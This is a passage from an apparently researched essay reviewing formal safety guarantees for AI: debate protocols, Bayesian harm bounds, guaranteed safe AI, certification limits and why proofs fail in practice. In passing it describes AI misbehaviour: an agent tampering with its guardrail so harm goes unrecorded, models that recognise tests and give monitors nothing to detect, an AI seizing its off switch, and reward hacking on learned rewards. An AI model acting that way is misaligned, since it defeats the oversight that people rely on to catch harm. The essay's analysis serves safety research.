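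Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a *simplex*, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list, finding the best action is NP-hard even when the model is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is hard. Whether infra-Bayesian agents can be fast in rich environments is an open question, and the results for the natural generalisations tried so far have been discouraging.

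### Prover-estimator debate

Debate is meant to reward an AI for correct work that is too complex for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges only a small part of the argument. In the older version, one debater splits its claim into parts and the opponent chooses which part to dispute.

A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and the debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Both debaters can quickly show that x isn't prime, but neither has a fast way to find the factor. The honest opponent therefore knows that the claim about one of the intervals is false, but can't tell which one.

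Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and may bet that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
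5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim. After d levels, a person checks a claim small enough to judge directly.

The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example, the estimator can give each interval a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know which interval contains it either, so it usually picks a true subclaim to which the estimator had given a 90% probability, and gains little.

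The theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is *ρ-stable*, the prover can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, against any estimator. *Soundness* means that for every prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average reward below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of its answers that are correct, plus a small error η. Together they imply that a prover trained against estimators that respond well to it does best by answering correctly.

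### When an argument is stable

An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the subclaims can't grow by more than a factor of ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with drug studies. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies find this. The claim fails if about 150 of the 600 are wrong. If those 150 are chosen at random, each of the 600 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 600 necessary steps fails if even one step is wrong. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1/600 chance of being wrong and the proof is still certain to fail, so ρ is 600.

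Adding up the errors shows that any argument with q subclaims is q-stable, so the method's usefulness depends on how far ρ is below q. With 10 subclaims and 5 levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. In the second case, the method has little advantage over disputing subclaims at random.

To support the assumption that real arguments have a small ρ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that scientific and legal conclusions often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, and that people should distrust an argument that depends on exact probabilities for vague claims. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker. They report no measurements of ρ, and leave open which practical questions have stable arguments. If one knows the right answers to the subclaims, one can measure ρ by solving a linear optimisation problem.

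Some safety claims look unfavourable. For example, "No part of this program leaks the password" is false if any part leaks it, so ρ equals the number of parts. Redundancy helps, because ρ is 1 when two safeguards both work and either one is enough.

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof by basing the definition on each subclaim's overall probability.

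Without stability, the method is less useful but not less safe, because the prover loses with a true argument while the estimator can still defeat false ones. Other assumptions matter more for safety. The soundness proof builds its estimator with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers have to rely on training to find one. The estimator may also be enormous. With 10 subclaims, 5 levels and ρ = 4, the formula for a guarantee of 95% correct answers gives about 5 × 10^22 operations per bit of the question, ignoring constants. The same guarantee requires the honest prover to have stable arguments on all but about 2 questions in a million, and to be able to answer every subclaim just as often.

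The person who judges the debate must also judge correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the open problems. The 95% figure is an average over questions, so the wrong answers can fall on exactly the questions where a mistake would be irreversible. Debate therefore doesn't remove the problem of traps.

### Harm bounds from a Bayesian posterior

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a separate guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to bound this probability when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Take three theories and a proposed action:

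| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The average probability of harm is 5.6%. The proposed rule is more cautious here. It picks theory B, which has the largest product, and uses B's 10% probability of harm as the bound.

The bound holds whenever the true theory has the highest posterior probability. If A is true, B's probability of harm must be at least as large as A's, because B has a smaller posterior but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large. If C is true, the bound fails because the real risk of 20% exceeds it.

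Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior if the data are i.i.d., the theories form a finite or infinite list and make different predictions about the data, and the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. The bound therefore holds from some point on, but the theorem doesn't specify that point, and a user can't tell whether it has passed. If two theories differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, which may be the catastrophe itself, it typically takes about a billion observations to tell them apart.

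An agent's data usually aren't i.i.d., because its actions influence what it observes. Bengio and colleagues consider this case too. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but Ville's inequality limits how far its posterior probability can fall. If its prior probability is w, the chance that its posterior ever drops below δw is at most δ. A guardrail could therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any theory whose posterior is at least δw.

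However, w may be tiny. If specifying the true theory takes 1,000 bits, a prior like Solomonoff's gives it a weight of 2^(−1000). With δ = 1%, the guardrail would have to take into account every theory with a posterior above about 10^(−303), and some of those theories would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

If the true theory isn't on the list, i.i.d. data favour the theories that fit the observations best, and these may be inaccurate about harm. Partial models are meant to weaken the assumption that the true theory is listed. The proposal also requires someone to supply a notion of harm, and enough computing power to approximate the posterior. If the approximation misses a plausible theory that predicts harm, the bound is too low and understates the risk. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent might tamper with the guardrail by steering towards states in which harm occurs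 but isn't recorded.

### Does alignment need proof?

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory that explains them. A trend can break when a system enters a new regime or developers switch to a different algorithm, and by then it may be too late to correct the forecast. She thinks conjectures with strong evidence behind them, like those of cryptography, could stand in where proofs are missing. Where a theorem about deep learning is out of reach, she hopes researchers can argue by analogy with simpler algorithms they understand. She also wants theorists and experimenters to work together.

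The comparison with cryptography is helpful but not entirely reassuring, because the hardness conjectures refuted in 2026 had also withstood years of attacks. People can also replace a broken cipher, but they cannot undo a trap.

Others think good behaviour in practice may be enough. In an online discussion of Paul Christiano's research agenda, a defender said developers could tell whether a certain learning method was working. The defender argued that they could probably validate it by experiment, without a provable bound, because no adversary was trying to make it fail. A sceptic asked what would happen if the method later met an unusually hard task, or if a change of context made many tasks harder at once.

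Each position is reasonable for a different kind of failure. Experiments suffice where failures are visible and reversible, as with a spam filter. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested, and they can't justify relying on trial and error where even one failure is unacceptable. This is the strongest part of Kosoy's case, though it does more to show that a proof is needed than that one can be found.

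Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admires Kosoy's work, thinks safety research has to deal explicitly with specific dangers, such as an AI taking control of its own off switch. In Kosoy's approach, a proof needn't mention the switch, because a low regret bound already rules out seizing it if that would lead to a bad score. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy and suspects that it leaves out the hard part. Kosoy replies that a cryptographic proof also covers every possible attack, within its assumptions, without listing them all.

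Byrnes and Kosoy also disagree about which algorithms the theorems will describe. Byrnes expects that an AI that only updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses will never invent concepts as people do. He argues that a more capable system would have to search for useful ideas in pursuit of goals, and that this search could become dangerous. He therefore thinks building a good prior is almost as hard as the whole safety problem. Kosoy answers that she is specifying what an algorithm should achieve, not how it works, and that her research includes the problem of dangerous hypotheses inside the prior. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including a deep learning system, must have low regret relative to some natural prior, though nobody can yet describe that prior for deep learning.

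Byrnes seems right that this last claim can't reassure anyone until somebody describes the prior, because the prior determines which environments the guarantee covers. Kosoy's reply about unlisted attacks is sound, but it also depends on the model. Her guarantees concern what an AI does through its intended output channel, so they don't cover an AI that exploits a flaw in its operating system. She has suggested running the AI in encrypted form as a remedy, but this is extremely inefficient.

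### Assumptions and their support

The theorems are proved, so the table lists only what they assume.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to an advisor | One of finitely many complete hypotheses is true | Plausible only for small, well-understood tasks |
| Delegation to an advisor | The advisor never enters a trap | Testable for common errors, only plausible for rare ones |
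| Delegation to an advisor | The advisor sometimes takes a best action | Testable where experts know the best action |
| Asking a mentor in new situations | Similar situations call for similar actions | Testable in familiar domains; a theorem shows that the guarantee fails without it |
| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | The class contains a true and useful partial model | Plausible; data can refute a particular model |
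| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | The learner can run fast enough | Proved for one linear case; several close variants are NP-hard |
| Prover-estimator debate | The honest prover can answer every subclaim | Testable on questions with known answers |
| Prover-estimator debate | Arguments are stable with a small ρ | Plausible for pooled evidence, false for long chains of necessary steps; measurable case by case |
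| Prover-estimator debate | Training finds a good enough estimator | Unproved; partly testable by experiment |
| Prover-estimator debate | The human judge is right about the final claim | Testable, except for errors that all judges share |
| Bayesian harm bounds | The true theory has a prior probability above zero | Plausible at best for the real world |
| Bayesian harm bounds | The true theory already has the highest posterior | Proved to hold eventually for i.i.d. data; no test shows when |
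| Bayesian harm bounds | The computed posterior is accurate | Testable on small problems, heuristic on large ones |

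## How guarantees fail in complex systems and what reduces the risk

A guarantee gives the probability of failure on the condition that its assumptions hold. Anyone deciding whether to switch a system on needs the probability without that condition, and it can be far higher. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, relate the two with a standard formula. If X is a failure and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

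P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a theorem limits the failure rate of a chemical plant's controller to one in a million. There is a 1% chance that an assumption of the theorem is false, and in that case the controller fails 10% of the time. The first term is about 1 in a million and the second is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1,000 in a million. The total is about one in a thousand, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. Sharpening the theorem therefore achieves almost nothing:

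| Improvement | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1,001 |
| Proved failure rate ten times lower | 1,000 |
| False assumption ten times less likely | 101 |
| Failure under a false assumption ten times less likely | 101 |
| False assumption and resulting failure each ten times less likely | 11 |

The 1% and the 10% are invented, and Ord and colleagues concede that real values are hard to estimate. As a rough guide, they use an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Serious flaws are probably more common, since many never lead to a retraction.

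Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. In 1999 physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given an error were only 1 in 100,000 per year, the total risk would be about 15 times the published bound.

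The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space haven't destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be here to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, in the model of the particular case and in the calculations. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates errors in the calculations but does not reduce errors in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

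If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, the true risk could be much higher but can be at most one in a million lower. The objection that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean a lower risk therefore holds for a stated risk of 40%, but not for one this small.

### When every assumption has to hold

Most guarantees depend on several assumptions at once. If ten assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% sure that all ten hold, we would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

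Dependence between the assumptions can change the result in either direction. If the assumptions are all true or all false together, they all hold with probability 95%. If at most one can be false, the probability is 50%. Suppose instead that a single cause, such as a badly chosen data source, has a 4% chance of making all ten false, and that each assumption also has a small chance of failing on its own, which brings its total chance of being false to 5%. All ten then hold with probability 86%.

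These figures measure how likely the proof is to apply, not how likely the system is to be safe. The consequences of a false assumption depend on what goes wrong, and in complex systems a small violation can have large effects.

### Small errors in a model

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested Bayesian learning on linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The standard model assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, but in their data it varied in size, as is common in practice. As the sample grew, the method put its probability on models with more and more features, so more data did not correct the mistake.

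Their repair raises the likelihood of the data to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, 1,000 examples count as much as 100 normally would. Their procedure, SafeBayes, learns η from the data and tends to choose a small value when the usual method fails to settle on a few models. The drawback is slower learning where a small η turns out to be unnecessary.

Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved a more extreme result in 2015. With sufficiently precise data, an arbitrarily small change to a Bayesian model can move its conclusion to almost any possible value. For example, an inspector considers "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely and takes one reading between 0 and 1, recorded to ten decimal places. Under both hypotheses every value is equally likely, so the probability of "safe" stays at 50% after the reading. If the inspector instead uses a "safe" model that never produces this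 exact reading, with the missing probability spread over the other values, the probability of "safe" falls to zero, even though the total variation distance between the old and new models is only one in 10 billion.

The alteration in this example is chosen after the reading is known, and rounding the reading to two decimals removes the effect. The theorem still shows that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct conclusion, which matters for harm bounds computed from a Bayesian posterior. But it concerns the worst nearby model, so it doesn't show that ordinary errors distort conclusions this much. Statisticians have developed many methods for handling incorrect models. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites some that coarsen the data, use only part of the information in them, or replace the likelihood with another loss function.

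### Predictions that change what they predict

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a company's app forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge each morning, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. If the actual number is 6,000 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 6,000 brings 3,000 cars. The company updates its forecast to 3,000 and gets 4,500 cars. As it keeps updating the forecast to match the latest count, traffic goes to 3,750, then 4,125, and eventually settles at 4,000, where forecast and traffic agree.

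If drivers react three times as strongly, the number of cars is 6,000 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 2,000 brings 3,000 cars. If each new forecast is the previous day's count, the next three counts are 1,500, 3,750 and 375. A forecast of 2,400 would be exactly right, but each update moves the forecast further from it. Each updated forecast matches the previous day's data exactly, so a test on those data would show no error.

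Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the data react weakly enough to the model. The threshold depends on the shape of the loss function. In the bridge example, traffic must change by less than one car when the forecast changes by one car.

Self-driving cars may face this problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. Even under constant conditions, this estimate is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Other drivers may also become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the test results would then come from traffic conditions that no longer exist.

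### Optimising against a proxy

Designers often optimise a measurable proxy because they can't measure what they want. Suppose an engineering program scores designs, and each score is the design's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the program picks the highest-scoring of 100 designs, the winner's score averages about 3.5 but its quality only 1.8, because part of its lead is luck. The same is true of the rule that makes the fewest training mistakes.

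Now suppose that one design in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds 10 points. Among 10,000 designs, about ten have the bug, and the winner is almost certainly one of them. Its quality averages only about 1.1, so searching more widely has made the result worse. A test on random designs would confirm that the scoring program is free of the bug on 99.9% of them, but the search favors the designs that trigger it.

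Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in 2024 about training language models on a learned reward. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Despite this penalty, if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. A guarantee for a proxy therefore has to cover the cases that optimisation favours, which an average over typical cases does not do.

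### Components that fail together

Engineers add redundant parts so that a system stays safe if one fails. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses occur in heavy fog that blinds both, they fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. This kind of dependence makes redundancy less effective, though it helps when every assumption has to hold.

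Parts built separately don't necessarily fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different AI models to detect malicious inputs, but models trained on much the same text may also miss the same attacks.

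### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify high confidence in an advanced AI system, because tests always assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. They propose a family of designs with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
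- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model could range from a simulator learned from data, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak, to a description that experts have fully audited. It need not predict everything. People are too complex to predict accurately, so the model can list a set of possible behaviours for them, and the verifier must then check every behaviour in the set. The partial models of infra-Bayesianism use the same idea.

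The main objection is that a proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

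Biology looks even harder. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Dickson's post replied that supporters usually have narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is fair, but such a proof doesn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list of prohibited ones.

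*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the fullest defence, arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be completely true. If a model allows everything that could really happen, a proof of safety in the model also holds in the real world, even if the model allows some things that couldn't happen.

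A warehouse robot shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Suppose the only assumption about people in the robot's model is that they move at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it is guaranteed never to hit anyone while moving, provided it starts to brake whenever someone is within 1 metre plus its own stopping distance. The guarantee doesn't depend on why people walk where they do, but it fails if somebody moves faster than that. And if the robot had to commit to a one-minute plan, the same guarantee would require everyone to be at least 120 metres away, so the robot would never move.

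Supporters therefore want to verify the system's behavior over short periods and keep a simple, trusted controller as a backup. The advanced controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. A monitor compares observations with the model and switches to the backup if they don't match. This works well for a robot that can stop, but it's less clear what the backup would be for an AI that gives advice or negotiates contracts, since a message can keep having effects after the AI has shut down.

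Model errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but 37% over 10,000.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic of the defence calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be useful, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitoring seems mistaken, because a guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. It is harder to answer the complaint about usefulness, because a model broad enough to be true of a whole society may rule out every useful action.

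Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. An AI might also have an accurate model that no person can audit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

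The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the programme because general models were acquiring the needed skills faster than he had expected. Nora Ammann, his successor as director, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The plan moves £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers", which was one of the programme's original aims.

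The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the world model is simpler. An earlier American project showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much human labour for large systems, but AI can now do much of the work. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

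The newsletter that published *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) has made a similar change, moving from guaranteed safe AI to AI security. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by the same writer, explains that a proof closes the gap between a program and its specification but not the gap between the specification and the world. It therefore treats proofs as one imperfect layer of defence among several. This aim is more modest than guaranteeing the safety of an AI system in society, and much more achievable.

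### Does a theorem rule out certification?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method of certifying an AI's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable. A *sound* method never certifies a misaligned system, a *complete* method certifies every aligned one, and a *tractable* method runs in polynomial time. Agarwal claims that any two of these properties are possible together.

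Checking whether a standard neural network satisfies even a simple property is NP-complete, so no sound and complete method is fast on all networks unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out any general method. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't apply to today's language models, which have finite memory.

The other theorem is that no sound and tractable method can be complete. Its proof assumes a verifier that tests finitely many inputs, then constructs an aligned and a misaligned system that give the same outputs on all of them. This argument is correct for a verifier that sees only outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, including its weights, and the proof doesn't cover a verifier that inspects them.

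In the paper's own example, each system answers 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that exceeds a threshold θ, and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal says that no finite set of queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can distinguish thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that reads θ can distinguish them with one comparison, and a verifier that can't read θ need only try the input 0.05. Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain if P = NP, but in that case a verifier that read the weights could decide the NP-complete network properties quickly.

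In an experiment in the paper, Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, then applied a fast method that uses the weights to bound the output over whole regions. The method certified 49% of the intended region, which contains infinitely many inputs. It failed on the rest because its bounds are crude, though Agarwal takes the failure as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear within each piece, so a computer could check them all exactly in a moment.

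The paper makes a good case that tests alone can't certify behaviour on unlimited inputs, and that no fast method will work for every possible network. But this doesn't show that alignment can't be certified, because developers may not need a method that works for every network. They can reject systems that a sound method fails to certify and redesign them until one passes, just as programmers write code that a proof checker can handle.

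The practical difficulty is more serious for large models. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* considers proving things about trained networks a non-starter. In one study, the computation needed for proofs about toy networks on a toy task grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. This is evidence only about current methods, but it is a better reason for pessimism than Agarwal's second theorem. Agarwal is still right that a safety claim should specify which inputs it covers, how often it may be wrong and what it leaves out.

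### Why theorems are still useful

Every argument for safety depends on assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model only makes these assumptions explicit, and the best defence of theorems in general is that they do the same. If a developer says that a system did well in testing and seems safe, a critic first has to work out what the claim assumes, whereas a theorem's assumptions are already listed. Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the collider argument because its steps had been published.

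Better theory can also make systems safer without proving that they are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dickson rightly objects that engineers still give estimates for bridges rather than guarantees. The history of bridges therefore supports combining theory with safety margins and inspections more than relying on proof alone.

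A list of assumptions can mislead too, because it may leave out one that everybody takes for granted, such as that the computer works as its manual describes. Precise numbers may also discourage people from asking about the second term of the formula.

### Reducing the risk

**Weaker assumptions** make the guarantee less likely to fail, but they can require more data or more cautious behaviour. For the spam filter, giving up realizability raised the number of messages needed from 370 to about 15,300. For the warehouse robot, allowing for people who run at 6 metres per second would triple the distance people can cover while the robot stops, so it would have to stop more often.

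**Monitoring** reduces the harm from a false assumption if the alarm comes in time and there is a safe fallback. In the chemical plant example, a monitor that prevented nine out of ten failures under a false assumption would reduce total failures from 1,001 to 101 per million. False alarms interrupt work, and frequent ones tempt staff to ignore the monitor. Self-checking algorithms can withhold an answer when their data look wrong. But an alarm is too late if an agent has already entered a trap, and hospitals may not learn for days who had sepsis. A model that recognises tests may also give a monitor nothing unusual to detect.

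**Bounds that degrade gradually** remain informative when an assumption is slightly false. If the spam filter's mail changes slightly, its error rate rises only slightly. But these bounds help least with rare disasters, where people most want guarantees. If the real distribution differs from the assumed one by a total variation distance of just 0.001, a proved rate of one in a million can rise to 1,001 in a million. Keeping such a bound useful would require knowing the distribution to within about one in a million, which is rarely possible.

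**Independent arguments** can reduce the risk from unsound arguments. If two arguments for the plant's safety each have a 1% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, both are unsound one time in 10,000. If the plant has a 10% chance of failing when its safety arguments are unsound, the second argument cuts the risk from unsound arguments from 1,000 to 10 per million. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. Its arguments were that such black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. Finding several good arguments takes a lot of work, and they add little if they share a mistaken premise.

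**Limiting the damage** works even when nobody can say which assumption will fail. A company can restrict what an AI agent may spend, start with a few users, or require approval for irreversible actions. These limits also reduce the system's benefits, and competitors may not accept them. Where limits are impossible, people need to be extremely confident that the system is safe. Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a collider that might destroy the Earth, the probability that the safety argument is unsound and disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good argument for a figure that low.

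A **safety case** brings these measures together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that formal proofs in such a case need traceable assumptions and a demonstration that the verified model matches the real system. A good case also lists *defeaters*, the findings that would undermine it. For the warehouse robot, these would include a person moving faster than 2 metres per second, a wet floor that lengthens the stopping distance, and a sensor that can't detect someone behind a shelf. Each needs a person or device to watch for it and a response decided in advance.

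Developers may overlook the defeaters that would embarrass them, so outsiders should search for more. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this with Google DeepMind's published safety case. They first asked a DeepMind researcher to clarify what its main claim was meant to be.
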